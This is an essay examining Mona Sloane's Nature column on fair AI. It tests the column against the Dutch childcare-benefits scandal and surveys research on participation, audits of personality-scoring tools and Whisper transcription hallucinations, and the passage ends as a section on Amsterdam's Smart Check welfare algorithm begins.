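# Mona Sloane's 2022 Nature column "To make AI fair, here's what we must learn to do"

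## What does the column say, and what happened in the Netherlands?

Mona Sloane's *To make AI fair, here's what we must learn to do* (2022) is a one-page column in the scientific journal Nature about how developers can build artificial intelligence without deepening social inequality. It appeared in May 2022 (volume 605, issue 7908, page 9). Sloane's *Curriculum Vitae* (2025) lists a doctorate in sociology from the London School of Economics and, for 2022, posts at New York University's engineering school, NYU Tandon, and at the University of Tübingen's AI Center in Germany. Sloane also belonged to NYU's Center for Responsible AI.

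The column is part of the debate over algorithmic fairness, which concerns whether automated decisions treat groups or individuals justly and how to measure this. The measures can be simple. For example, *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) re-examines a profile that the Dutch education agency DUO used to pick students for checks on their grants. It tests whether students with a non-European migration background had the same chance of being labelled "high risk" as students with a Dutch or European background. Where the chances differ, a developer may try technical debiasing, changing a system's data, training or outputs to reduce the measured difference. Amsterdam later tried this on a welfare algorithm called Smart Check.

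Sloane argues that AI developers "must learn to collaborate with social scientists and the people affected" by their systems. Achieving equity, accountability and transparency, in her account, takes "practical know-how". This summary relies on NYU Tandon's *To make AI fair, here's what we must learn to do*, a short notice that quotes the column. In this debate, the affected people are those about whom a system makes or informs decisions, whether or not they use it. They include the parent who claims a benefit as well as the civil servant who uses the system.

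The passages that NYU Tandon quotes from the column are close to what researchers call a sociotechnical view, which treats a system as the software together with the people, rules and institutions around it. It may well be fair to infer that technical debiasing is not enough, but the quoted passages don't mention debiasing. Sloane's example, the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal, is a good test of the sociotechnical view because the software, the rules and the officials each did damage, and the official records show much of what each one did.

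### How the tax office flagged families

The Dutch state has paid a childcare benefit since 2005. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), it covers up to 96% of the cost for low-income households and a third for high earners. The benefits office of the tax administration pays the money in advance, based on the parents' own estimate, and settles the account afterwards. Parents must pay the rest and be able to prove that they did. The poorest families therefore received the most and could owe the most if the office reclaimed the money.

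From 2013 the office used a "risk classification model" to choose which applications its staff should check. *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a July 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), gives the fullest description of the model. Staff trained it on examples of correct and incorrect applications. It compared each application with those examples on a few dozen indicators, such as the distance between home and childcare centre, and gave it a score between 0 and 1. Applications that more closely resembled the incorrect examples scored higher. One employee told the authority that staff manually checked the hundred highest-scoring applications each month, but the office elsewhere described a cut-off score of 0.8, topped up with the highest-scoring applications below it. The official who opened a file could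 not see which indicators had led to its selection.

A flag could delay the advance payment and usually led to a request for documents. If the official accepted the documents, the office paid, including any arrears. The office's director described the model as a way to catch errors early and spare parents large repayments later. But Amnesty International reports that the office suspended parents' benefits and often didn't answer when they asked which documents were missing or what was wrong with the ones they had sent. It also reports that the reviewing official could mark a parent as a fraudster for any error, however small.

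One of the indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Lacking it raised the score, though the director said it could not produce a high score alone. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens could prove the indicator's use from March 2016 to October 2018. The tax administration said the use dated back to 2013, but nobody had documented the earlier training runs. The office removed the indicator when retraining showed that it no longer had predictive value. The authority judged its use unlawful and discriminatory because the office had no objective justification for the distinction. Amnesty International calls it racial profiling. In its *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), the authority fined the Minister of Finance €2.75 million for breaches of data protection law.

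*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) repeats a persistent mistake about this indicator by describing an algorithm that treated dual nationality as a risk factor. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found that the algorithm counted a Dutch citizen with a second nationality simply as Dutch. The confusion probably arises because the office did keep records of second nationalities, which was unlawful in itself, and its staff looked them up in some fraud investigations.

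### Why the bills were so large

A missing signature could cost a family tens of thousands of euros because of the repayment rule. The Venice Commission's *Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens* (2021), written by the Council of Europe's advisers on constitutional law at the request of the Dutch parliament, describes this "all or nothing" approach. If a parent could not prove the hours of care or the full personal contribution, the office reclaimed the benefit for the entire year, and it could go back five years. A parent who had received €30,000 and could not account for a few hundred would owe the whole €30,000.

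This approach predated the model. When the government drafted the benefits law in 2004, the Council of State, its legal adviser, recommended a hardship clause. According to the parliamentary inquiry's report, *Ongekend onrecht* (Tweede Kamer, 2020), the cabinet refused, saying the office had to run like a machine. In 2009 the state's lawyer advised the office to assess parents individually, but the office chose the stricter reading of the law. Parents who went to court sometimes won at first, but the office appealed and won before the Council of State's judicial division. On 23 October 2019 the division changed its position and began to consider whether repayments were proportionate. The Venice Commission concluded that the wording of the law had never required the harsher interpretation.

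Officials made matters worse with manual investigations, which started from staff tips and did not require a high risk score. In 2013 news broke of a criminal scheme that had brought people from Bulgaria to register in the Netherlands and claim benefits. Under political pressure, the tax administration set up an anti-fraud team, the CAF, which went after childminding agencies and treated all their clients as a group. It assumed that 80% of the recipients were "bad" and 20% "good". In its best-known case, CAF 11, the tax administration stopped the benefits of whole groups of parents, and in the end nobody found any fraud. In two cases officials requested data on every applicant of a particular nationality, and the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens also judged the use of nationality in such investigations discriminatory.

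Officials could also label a parent's case "intent or gross negligence", which barred the parent from repaying in instalments. Amnesty International reports that they applied this label by default, without checking, to supposed fraudsters who owed more than €3,000. The office applied it to some 25,000 to 35,000 people between 2012 and 2019, and according to the Venice Commission, it had no proper grounds in 94% of these cases. Amnesty International says the tax administration had a motive, because it had to show that its fraud detection paid for itself, and every euro it recovered counted towards that whether or not the accusation was true.

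The parliamentary committee called what happened to the parents an unprecedented injustice. It blamed the legislature for a harsh law that left no room for individual circumstances, the tax administration for handling people's cases as a mass process, and the administrative courts for years of acquiescence. Its remit excluded blacklists and risk profiles that included nationality, so it did not investigate the algorithm. The government resigned in January 2021, a month after the committee reported. A second parliamentary inquiry, which produced the report *Blind voor mens en recht*, looked at the state's fight against fraud more widely. One member summed up its findings in the Tweede Kamer by saying that cabinet, parliament, administration and courts had all failed.

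### The column's figures against the records

NYU Tandon dates the scandal to 2013, when the office started using the model. *Jeugdbescherming en de toeslagenaffaire* (2022), a study by the Dutch statistics agency CBS, traces the problems back to about 2004, and the compensation scheme covers wrongful decisions from 2005 to 2019. The public learned of the affair in 2018.

The column, as NYU Tandon quotes it, says "tens of thousands" of people were "needlessly impoverished". That number is right for people wronged, since the authorities had recognised more than 25,000 victims by July 2022, and 42,000 parents had come forward a year earlier. Not all of them necessarily became poor, because a parent could qualify for compensation with as little as €1,500 at stake. But poverty was certainly common enough that the former head of the tax administration, Uijlenbroek (2020), told the parliamentary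 committee in *Schriftelijke verklaring van J.J.M. Uijlenbroek* that the recoveries had plunged families into it and strained relationships.

The column puts the number of children placed in foster care at "more than 1,000". This matches the count of 1,115 that CBS published in October 2021 and that members of the Tweede Kamer (2021) asked the government about. GGZ Totaal, a Dutch mental-health magazine, later reported an updated figure of 1,675, and a September 2023 data match in the papers of the Eerste Kamer, the Dutch senate, found confirmed removal orders for 1,819 children. "Foster care" is a little too narrow, because some of the children went to institutions.

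It is less clear whether the scandal caused these removals. CBS compared affected families with similar families whom the tax office had left alone. The affected families already had more child-protection measures before their troubles with the benefit began, which CBS attributed to circumstances such as single parenthood and low income. Afterwards their rate did not rise significantly, and it was no higher than in the matched group. The study was limited to just under 5,000 victims, could not separate removals from other protection measures, and had no data on the size of the debts, so it treated a family that owed €1,500 the same as one that owed €50,000.

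The Commissie Toeslagen en Uithuisplaatsingen, a commission under Mariëtte Hamer that investigated the removals, disagreed in March 2025. It concluded that the wrongful recoveries played a large part in the families' problems and therefore in the removals, as quoted by the legal news site Advocatie (2025). Both findings could be true, since an average over debts of every size may hide a strong effect in the worst cases. Still, the column presents the removals as a result of the penalties, which the statistical evidence has not proven.

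### How far the example supports the thesis

If the office had debiased its model in 2013 and dropped the nationality indicator, foreign parents would have been selected for checks more fairly. That matters because discrimination is a harm even when the parent passes the check. But any parent who failed, Dutch or foreign, would still have faced a demand to repay a full year's benefit. The change would not have helped the families in CAF 11 or those who were in trouble before the model existed, and Uijlenbroek places many of the cases between 2010 and 2015. Amnesty International calls the model a small but important part of the scandal.

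So the example is strong evidence for a sociotechnical view. A developer who looked only at the scores would have missed the rule that turned a small error into a ruinous debt, and a social scientist or an affected parent could have quickly pointed it out.

The Dutch case is weaker evidence that collaboration between developers and such people would have prevented the disaster, because the government had already received repeated warnings. According to the Tweede Kamer's committee, officials at the social affairs ministry warned in August 2013 that demanding full repayment was a heavy punishment for parents who had acted in ignorance. Letters about the problem began reaching the minister that December, and four government advisory bodies raised the alarm about the benefits system in 2016 and 2017. Parents objected, appealed and complained to the national ombudsman, but the rule stayed the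 same for years. Sloane already knew that people can be heard without effect, having warned in 2020 of "participation-washing", superficial or exploitative involvement that passes for real influence. But the column addresses its call to AI developers, while the people who could have changed the repayment rule were ministers, legislators, judges and senior tax officials.

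## Which of Sloane's studies lie behind the argument?

By May 2022, Sloane had been making a version of the column's argument for almost three years. In *AI's social sciences deficit* (2019), she and the anthropologist Emanuel Moss noted that technologists increasingly looked to social scientists for help with harmful or biased AI. They advised technologists to make full use of the social sciences, not just their quantitative methods.

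Quantitative methods can establish that a speech recogniser makes more mistakes with one group of speakers than with another. But somebody first has to decide what a correct transcript looks like, and you can't tell from an error rate who decided or whom they asked. To find that out, a researcher has to interview people or watch them work.

### Participation as work, consultation and justice

Asking more people, the obvious remedy, was becoming popular by 2020. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) warned against "participation-washing" in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, their response to a machine-learning workshop's call for papers on more democratic and participatory systems. They published a revised version under the same title in 2022, five months after the column.

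The paper explains participation-washing through examples from other fields. Development agencies manufacture the consent of local communities, companies invite users to "co-creation" sessions to get product ideas, and urban planners hold stakeholder meetings that legitimise unjust plans. *Power to the People?* (2022) is more hopeful about participation but also warns of organisers who use participants' voices for aims set in advance.

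Sloane and colleagues use the term "participation as work" for many activities that hardly anyone calls participation. ImageNet, a collection of millions of pictures that much image recognition relies on, exists because hundreds of thousands of people took photographs and online pieceworkers labelled them. Wikipedia's writers supply text for language systems. People who solve a reCAPTCHA, the puzzle that tells humans from bots, classify images, and drivers who use Google Maps produce its traffic data. Sloane and colleagues want companies to ask participants for consent, let them opt out and pay them. For example, a website could provide an alternative to reCAPTCHA, and companies could pay pieceworkers fairly and give content moderators proper support.

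The 2022 version adds an example about debiasing. After critics complained that image datasets contained too few faces from minority groups, Google sent contractors into the streets to collect selfies from members of these groups for small rewards. The authors argue that people in such projects often get partial or deceptive information and are in a weak position to refuse the money. Trying to make a system fairer to a group can therefore involve treating its members badly.

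Still, the word "participation" may be too generous for some of these cases. A driver whose phone reports a traffic jam has no say in the product, and a company could use the paper's vocabulary to boast that billions of people participate in its products. The authors use the word because it draws attention to what developers owe to the people whose labour they use. That reasoning works well for moderators and pieceworkers, whose hours an employer can count, but it is much less clear what Google would owe someone for a single drive to work.

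Participation as consultation is closer to the ordinary meaning of participation. Designers hold a workshop, a hackathon or an online call for ideas, then have no further contact with the participants. This is common in architecture and urban planning, and among foundations and corporations. The organisers often don't know whom to invite or how to run the event. When cities require a workshop for a building permit, it can become a performance in which the experts ignore what they hear. Sloane and colleagues accept that short consultations are sometimes the best available option, but ask organisers to design each one for its context and to keep checking whether they are getting "the right information from the right people".

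The most demanding form is participation as justice, in which designers and affected people work together for a long time on the structural causes of harm, for example by creating ways to seek redress. Sloane and her co-authors want these partnerships to be genuine and both sides to share knowledge, which they admit is difficult when the design is a trade secret. They draw on several research traditions, including one that treats disabled people as expert designers of everyday life. They also cite the residents' association of Atlantic Towers in Brooklyn, which fought a landlord's plan for facial recognition and won. This is an odd example of taking part in design, since the residents wanted the system stopped.

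### Can a just product scale?

The paper's main argument is that participation clashes with the way technology companies grow. A product scales when a company can sell it in new places without a proportional rise in costs. Suppose patients at one hospital help design a tool that decides who sees a doctor first. The tool reflects their needs and their hospital's data. If the company then sells it to a hospital in another country, patients there may need something different, but the company's business plan is based on the assumption that nobody has to ask them. The new users end up adapting the product themselves, by correcting its errors or putting up with them. Sloane and colleagues conclude that the early participation loses value as the product spreads, and that companies need fresh participation in each new setting.

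They conclude from this that "budgets must be set aside" for the extra participation. They also draw a much stronger conclusion, that given the extractive logic of corporate machine learning, "it appears impossible" to design products that are genuinely just. The 2020 version applied this second claim to machine learning in general. The revision limits it to corporate environments, though it adds that the same can happen in the public sector.

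The scaling argument supports only the weaker conclusion. Suppose a company spends F on developing a product, earns r in each new place after its other local costs, and pays c there for participation. After n places, its profit is n(r − c) − F. As long as r is larger than c, each new place still adds to profit, but by less than it would without participation. Companies already bear such local costs when they translate a product or adapt it to a country's laws. A rival that skips participation can charge less, so a conscientious company might lose its market unless buyers or the law demanded the same of everyone. That is a good argument for regulation, but it doesn't make a just commercial product impossible.

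Atlantic Towers better supports the stronger conclusion. No amount of spending on participation would have satisfied the residents, because they didn't want the product at all. If affected people have a real right to refuse, a company whose revenue depends on a system they would reject cannot both respect that right and stay in business. The paper doesn't estimate how many commercial systems are like this.

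Companies' practices fit either reading. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, interviewed 12 industry practitioners and public-engagement experts for *Going public* (2023) and found that participation in commercial AI labs was piecemeal, gave participants no power over decisions and had little lasting effect on the labs. A later article, *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, reports that companies now commonly name public participation as an aspiration. Twelve interviews is a small sample, but they suggest that companies can adopt the language of participation without handing over any control.

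Sloane and colleagues also propose a searchable database of design failures, especially failures of participation. It would cover all sectors and link each case to issues such as racial or class inequality. It would also include the people a design had left out, and account for people who refuse to "get counted". The database could be very useful to a developer planning a consultation, but someone would have to supply the cases. *Going public* found that labs had no incentive to be open about their use of participation. They would have even less reason to report that it had gone wrong.

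### An audit of personality scores

Sloane's empirical work of the same period instead tested commercial systems from outside. *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction* (Rhea, Markey and colleagues, 2022) examined Humantic AI and Crystal, two products that infer a job applicant's personality from a résumé or a LinkedIn profile. Employers can use the scores to rank candidates. Sloane was one of eight authors, along with data scientists, a psychologist and the journalist Hilke Schellmann.

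Following earlier work by Sloane, the team tested what the vendors had to assume rather than whether personality predicts success at work. If an employer may compare one candidate's résumé with another's LinkedIn profile, the same person should get roughly the same score from either. The researchers recruited 94 graduate students in technical subjects at New York University, made several versions of their résumés and ran them through the products. They then calculated rank correlations, which equal 1 if the candidates stay in the same order and are near 0 if the two orders are unrelated. For tests used to make decisions about individuals, they took 0.90 as the minimum.

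Crystal failed to give consistent scores when the researchers changed only a résumé's format, from PDF to plain text. Scores for the two formats had a correlation of 0.82 for dominance and 0.83 for influence, and a few applicants' steadiness scores doubled or halved. The correlations between Crystal's résumé and LinkedIn scores ranged from 0.23 to 0.53. Humantic AI's scores were largely consistent across file formats, but for the 27 students whose résumés didn't mention LinkedIn, the correlations between résumé and LinkedIn scores ranged from −0.31 to 0.30, about what one would expect from unrelated numbers. When a résumé did contain a LinkedIn address, Humantic AI took information from the profile and linked it to any e-mail address in the document. A later "résumé" that was blank except for that e-mail address received the same scores.

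Technical debiasing would miss this kind of unfairness. A product that scored everyone at random would pick members of every group at about the same rate, so it could pass a test for group differences while treating each applicant arbitrarily. The audit found the problem by using the concept of reliability, which psychologists have long applied to their own tests. So social science made a real difference here, although its contribution was itself a quantitative method.

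The audit is weaker evidence for involving affected people. Rhea and colleagues acknowledge that they did not carry out stakeholder evaluations. The students consented to supply data and received their own personality profiles as small compensation, which counts as work in the participation paper's terms. The team also did not follow any hiring decisions, so the study does not show how many people lost a job because of a file format.

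A week into the audit, Humantic AI noticed what the researchers were doing and offered to work with them. They declined, to avoid conflicts of interest, and so gave up possible access to the company's data and model. This complicates the column's call for collaboration, because a social scientist who works with a developer can learn more and perhaps change the product, but is in a worse position to tell the public that the product doesn't work.

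### Sentences that nobody spoke

Two years after the column, Sloane and Schellmann took part in *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024), a study of OpenAI's speech recogniser, Whisper. The team looked for "hallucinations", passages in a transcript that nobody had spoken. Whisper was already widely used, with one recent version downloaded more than 4.2 million times in a month (Fortune, 2024).

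The researchers used 13,140 short recordings from AphasiaBank, an archive of interviews with a control group and with people who have aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. They ran the recordings through Whisper in April and May 2023. Invented text tended to differ between runs, so they picked out recordings whose two transcripts diverged and contained more words than the speaker had said, then checked these by hand. In one recording, the speaker mentions bread and peanut butter. Whisper added a made-up recipe with softened butter in April and one with egg wash in May.

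The researchers found invented text in the transcripts of 187 recordings, or 1.4%. These recordings produced 312 faulty transcripts, 38% of which contained something harmful, such as violence, a false statement about someone's health or a link to a website. Invented text appeared for 1.7% of recordings of speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of those in the control group. Pauses probably explain much of the difference. Recordings of people with aphasia were silent or nearly silent for 41% of their length, against 15% in the control group, and longer silences made invented text more likely. Once the researchers controlled for silence and the number of words, the additional effect of aphasia was statistically uncertain.

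Even a gap of half a percentage point matters because of the type of error. Readers can often guess the right word when one is misheard, but a fluent invented sentence looks like something the speaker said. The standard measure of accuracy, which counts wrong, missing and added words, doesn't distinguish between the two. The study probably undercounts hallucinations, because it missed any that Whisper repeated identically in both runs. Its comparison with other companies is less convincing. Systems from five competing providers invented nothing similar on the 187 recordings, but the researchers had selected these recordings because Whisper failed on them.

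Engineers have since fixed much of the problem. When Koenecke and colleagues tested the 187 recordings again in December 2023, only 12 still produced hallucinations, probably because OpenAI had updated Whisper. The modified version of Whisper in *CrisperWhisper* (2024) produced no harmful inventions on the recordings the study had identified, although it got stuck in repetitive loops on ten of them. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) reports that Whisper still writes sentences when the audio contains only music, noise or the sound of an empty room. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026), Aparin, Popov and colleagues cut one large Whisper model's hallucination rate on this much harsher test from 87% to 27% by adjusting its internal representation of the sound.

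None of these repairs obviously required advice from people with aphasia, and the 2024 study had no such advice. It urged OpenAI to include people with aphasia in designing its systems, and acknowledged that no one on the research team had the condition.

The same five researchers later consulted people with aphasia for *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026). They trained in a method for communicating with people who have aphasia and surveyed seven members of a support group at Boston University. Six members compared ways of transcribing a hesitant sentence, and all six chose the version without filler words, fragments or repetitions because it best reflected what the speaker had meant to say. The researchers made this their standard for a correct transcript.

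That choice affected the ranking of commercial products. Whisper made significantly fewer errors than Amazon's service on speakers with aphasia when the transcripts kept most hesitations, but Amazon's did better under the standard the six people consulted had chosen. This is the best evidence in Sloane's work that consulting even a handful of affected people can change a technical result. The effect was modest, though, since average error rates for speakers with aphasia varied by no more than two percentage points between standards, and all six services still made more errors with them than with other speakers. The transcripts dated from October 2023, so the ranking was out of date when it appeared. Mei and colleagues add that some people still in speech therapy would like a record of their hesitations, to follow their progress. In the terms of the participation paper, this consultation suited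 its context well, but it gave the participants no power over the companies.

### From developers to institutions

Sloane's writing has meanwhile moved away from developers. The quotation marks in the title of her 2024 commentary, *Controversies, contradictions, and "participation" in AI*, suggest that she was still suspicious of the term. The commentary is part of a special issue of Big Data & Society, whose editors want to show that AI's public presence can limit participation as well as democratise technology, according to *New publication and special issue on the controversiality of AI* (2025), a notice from Human-IST, an institute at the University of Fribourg.

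In *Boolean Clashes* (2025), an opinion article about recruiting, Sloane argues that bias can arise anywhere in a network of people and machines, so regulators won't remove it by checking only an AI system's outcomes. Rhea and colleagues had described how this might happen with personality scores. One employer could interview everyone whose match with an ideal candidate exceeds 90%, while another could rank applicants by steadiness and keep only the top 25. In NYU Tandon's *Hiring AI to hire people*, Sloane adds that recruiters use many tools at once, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell where software decided without human intervention. If Sloane is right, a developer who followed all the column's advice could still supply a tool that a recruiter used unfairly.

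The 2026 book *Predicted* widens the subject to society as a whole. Sloane summarises it in *"Predicted" Author Mona Sloane on AI's Vision for Society*, a September 2026 post for University of California Press. Sloane describes AI as a "social infrastructure" that shapes how people relate to one another and puts calculating probabilities ahead of other forms of judgement in schools, health care and the labour market. Sloane calls this the "prediction paradigm". The greatest risk, Sloane argues, is that people silently come to treat the future as settled and stop debating it. In the column, Sloane wanted developers to collaborate with the people their systems affect. Sloane now wants the public to deliberate about which futures with AI it wants and what technology is for, and welcomes the disputes over new data centres as a start. This would give people outside the industry a say in whether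 to build a system as well as how.

However, the prediction paradigm applies to only part of the column's example. Sloane describes prediction as the design principle of all AI, including systems that follow fixed rules. The Dutch benefits office used predictions to select parents for checks, but the largest debts came from a repayment rule that involved no probabilities.

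## How have fairness and responsible-AI researchers responded?

Researchers have responded far more to Sloane's work on participation than to the *Nature* column, which hardly anyone seems to have discussed at length. NYU Tandon quoted the column without comment. *Power to the People?* and an essay by Sharvari Bondre, published by the Technical University of Munich, both came out after it but cite her participation paper and not the column. A one-page opinion piece gives other researchers no data to reanalyse and no method to test, so we can't infer from their silence whether they agree with it.

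The participation paper gave researchers the term "participation-washing" for a problem many already worried about. *From inclusion to illusion*, a 2025 workshop paper by Corsi, Melis and colleagues, credits Sloane's team with coining it. Two of the twelve interviewees in *Going public* used the term when explaining what made participation difficult at AI companies. In *RelAItionship Building*, Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025) used the participation paper's three forms of participation (as work, consultation and justice) to collect a varied sample of AI projects.

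### Should participation grow?

Abeba Birhane wrote *Power to the People?* with six researchers from DeepMind and Google while she was an intern at DeepMind. They take the warning about participation-washing seriously but still want more participation, because people outside the development team know things the designers don't.

They also disagree with Sloane's team about what counts as participation, which is partly a dispute about words. Sloane and her co-authors included drivers whose phones supply traffic data, whereas Birhane's team holds that participating "requires knowing that one is participating". Birhane's team also warns against confusing participation with labour or consultation, which are two of the three forms in Sloane's paper. But it doesn't apply this distinction strictly, since its own classification includes people who label data.

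Two language projects show what Birhane's team means. Masakhane is an online community of more than 400 people from over 20 countries who work on machine translation for African languages. Its members control how they work, voting on meeting agendas and moving freely between roles, and they have produced tests for translation from English into 39 languages. However, a company with more computing power could take the shared data and profit from it more than the speakers do. In New Zealand, Māori speakers control both how they work and what happens to their data. In 2018, they recorded and annotated 300 hours of their language in ten days, then kept the recordings from outside companies because they wanted Māori people to build the tools and benefit from them.

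Birhane and colleagues add 17 questions for anyone who plans to involve the public. These include whether participants can ask whether the product should exist, whether they can withdraw without harm to themselves or their community, what they will own, and whether their advice can still change earlier decisions, such as which data to collect. A company that held one workshop on a nearly finished product would have trouble with most of these questions.

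The team also argues that private companies' consultations cannot replace democratic politics, especially where the state uses coercion. On this view, parliament should have settled the Dutch benefits office's repayment rule, although for years it did not correct the way the office applied the law.

### What companies and researchers do

For *Going public*, the Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed nine people at AI companies and three outside experts between September 2022 and January 2023. It sent 47 personal invitations, and many who accepted were already interested in participatory or ethical AI. Such a sample should exaggerate how much public participation labs do. Yet most interviewees could give little detail about any at their own company, which makes the finding that labs do little of it more believable. Confidentiality may, however, have kept some from mentioning projects they knew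 of.

The interviewees most often mentioned consulting outsiders about a product, generally subject experts rather than members of the public. One person at a large company recalled being told to "go back and get a different answer" from participants. Many said practitioners lacked the skills for long-term work with the public, often because they had no background in social science. This supports the column's point about practical know-how.

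General-purpose models made it harder to consult the public. One interviewee had brought members of the public together to discuss the benefits and harms of AI models in general, but the discussion lacked focus and the company saw little use in it. People find it easier to comment on a tool with a clear purpose. Bondre adds that a community that adapts a general model to its own needs may still inherit biases from the original that it had no say in. These problems have grown since the interviews because many products now run on a few general-purpose models.

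To study how AI projects find participants, Kim and colleagues examined descriptions of 37 projects and interviewed five researchers, four of them academics and one at a nonprofit. The projects mostly recruited people who would use the system to make decisions, or people who supplied and labelled data. Some left out the people the system would affect. One team building a hospital tool, for example, involved health workers but not patients. Sloane calls for collaboration with the people a system affects, but a project can involve many "stakeholders" without including any of them.

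Researchers usually started the recruitment themselves and went through organisations such as charities. All five interviewees relied heavily on personal contacts. Cold calls worked less well, and one interviewee said a colleague had e-mailed dozens of local nonprofits without finding a partner. Three of the five said that partner organisations no longer used the tools they had built together, because researchers had moved to other universities or because a nonprofit had changed how it collected data, which made the algorithm obsolete.

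A project can help its partners even if nobody uses the tool it produces. Some partners gained funding, better data or more credibility with government, and one nonprofit benefited from the research although it chose not to use the algorithm day to day. But these are the researchers' accounts. Kim and colleagues interviewed no community groups and recruited interviewees through their own networks, so the study is better evidence about the obstacles researchers face than about whether participation helps anyone.

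### A roundtable at Google

Google has tried something close to the collaboration Sloane asks for. *The Equitable AI Research Roundtable (EARR)* (Smith-Loud, Smart and colleagues, 2023) describes a group that Google researchers have run since 2019 with paid outside experts from universities and nonprofits, who worked on subjects such as education, law, economic development and criminal justice. A product team would show the experts how its tool worked and where it had already failed, then ask which harms to tackle first.

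In one case, teams wanted the experts to approve methods of estimating people's demographic characteristics so they could test whether a product worked equally well for different groups. The experts raised the more basic question of whether people had any reason to trust a big technology company with such data. Technical debiasing often depends on this data, and calculating error rates would not have revealed this problem. Another team, building an image generator, brought a list of possible harms and asked whether it had judged their severity correctly. The experts first explained the harms that the affected groups already faced in areas such as health care and policing.

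The evidence that the roundtable worked comes from its participants. Nine Google researchers and eight outside members wrote the assessment, based on their experiences and the records of past sessions. They report that product teams came to see fairness as a question of values as well as measurement, and that the discussions supplied material for testing models. They may well be right, but they did not compare these teams with others that had not attended, and most of their examples describe changes in how a team thought rather than in what it released.

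The roundtable had no veto and no formal part in Google's system for approving AI, although that system sometimes referred teams to it. Its members were mainly professors, directors and researchers. Many may have shared the experiences of the groups they spoke for, but Google chose them as experts. The roundtable is therefore closer to Sloane's idea of working with social scientists than to working with the people affected, which she also proposes.

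### Cost, representation and disagreement

Practitioners complain most about the money and time that participation takes. One researcher told Kim and colleagues that projects with community groups were harder to fund than work on defence and security. Another had left out a group of affected people because the necessary approvals might have added years to the study. Participation also burdens the groups involved, since a small charity has to spare staff for meetings.

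Kim and colleagues suggest that universities spread the burden of participation by maintaining long-term relationships with community groups, so that each new project doesn't start from nothing. Several interviewees in *Going public* wanted regulators to push companies into participation, and two pointed to the US approval process for medical devices as a model. One of them also expected companies to look for ways around such rules. Some consultations are less demanding, though. Mei and colleagues settled on a new standard for a correct transcript after hearing from six people with aphasia.

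One objection to so small a group is that its participants may not represent the people affected. Bondre observes that educated, tech-savvy people often dominate participatory projects because they are easier to reach. Birhane's team accepts that every invitation excludes someone, usually the worst-off. Drawing on public policy research, Corsi and colleagues also question the legitimacy of company panel members who claim to speak for others, because those people cannot remove them the way voters can remove a politician. Bondre recommends deliberately seeking out marginalised people and involving them from the start, when the problem is still open. One of Kim's interviewees thought that even a small, biased sample would have been better than leaving a group out.

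How much this objection matters depends on what the participants are there to do. Suppose a fault affects a share p of the people a system judges. A panel of n people chosen at random will include at least one affected person with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. For a panel of twelve, that is 72% if the fault affects one person in ten, but only 11% if it affects one in a hundred. A developer who recruited the panel at an advice centre, where people bring their complaints, would probably find the fault sooner because the sample was unrepresentative. But the same panel would be a poor guide to how many innocent families the public would agree to investigate to catch one fraudster, a question for which representation and legitimacy matter a great deal.

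Participants may also disagree. *Power to the People?* asks organisers to plan for disagreement and for differences in power within the group, which talk of a single "community" can hide. Corsi and colleagues worry that organisers may use participation to smooth over conflicts that ought to stay political. A product can sometimes satisfy both sides. For example, a speech recogniser could offer one transcript with hesitations for people in speech therapy and another without them for everyone else. But that kind of compromise isn't possible when participants disagree about whether to build a system at all.

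Developers and participants can disagree about that as well. Bondre cites a Danish project on municipal job placement in which data scientists assumed they would build algorithms to profile individuals, while the caseworkers thought the real problem was contradictions within the organisation. Bondre argues that it is hard for even a well-designed process to end in a decision not to build, because the money and careers behind it depend on a technical result. Birhane and colleagues rightly count refusal as a form of participation, but the Māori speakers could refuse because they held the recordings. Few participants in a company's project hold anything the company needs.

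### Can critics help to build?

Some developers complain that social scientists find fault without helping to build anything. In *A toolkit of dilemmas*, Domínguez Hernández and Galanos (2023) concede much of this, although they draw on the critical tradition themselves. They admit that its recommendations can be "loose and vague" and hard to apply when a team is under pressure to release a product. They also fear that opponents of science could exploit a critique that treats every finding as relative.

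In reply, they offer developers three choices to discuss and justify: whether to start from a problem or from the data they happen to have, whether to build for many settings or for one, and whether to trust their measurements or examine what those measurements leave out. An auditor could then ask why the developers made those choices. In one of their examples, developers rely on old records that classify everyone as male or female, and the resulting system misreads transgender people's bodies. Starting from transgender people's needs might require new data, which costs more.

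The Dutch benefits office started with the data it had, building its model from old applications. If it had started with the problem that parents made mistakes, it might have written clearer letters instead.

Even so, the toolkit is open to the complaint it is meant to answer. Domínguez Hernández and Galanos compare their dilemmas to the riddles Zen students meditate on, and that comparison may not reassure developers who are working to a deadline. The personality audit that Sloane worked on answers the complaint better, because it showed the vendors that something as trivial as a file format could change an applicant's score.

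Computer scientists also have their own reasons to avoid this work, so vague criticism is only part of the problem. *Articulation Work and Tinkering for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2024) quotes an early fairness researcher who recalled that most of the field did not see the subject as important for the first few years. Another searched the web for "fair analytics" and found only a job fair. Computer science has since embraced fairness research, but several of the researchers who spoke to Kim and colleagues still felt they had to produce technical advances for their careers. In some of their teams, one group dealt with the community while another wrote the software, so the people building the system took little part in deciding whom to involve.

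## Did debiasing and consultation make Amsterdam's welfare algorithm fair?

From 2019 to 2023, Amsterdam developed Smart Check, an algorithm for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. The city corrected a bias against foreigners in the algorithm and consulted benefit recipients. Its officials knew about the childcare-benefits scandal and hoped to show that a city could use such an algorithm fairly.

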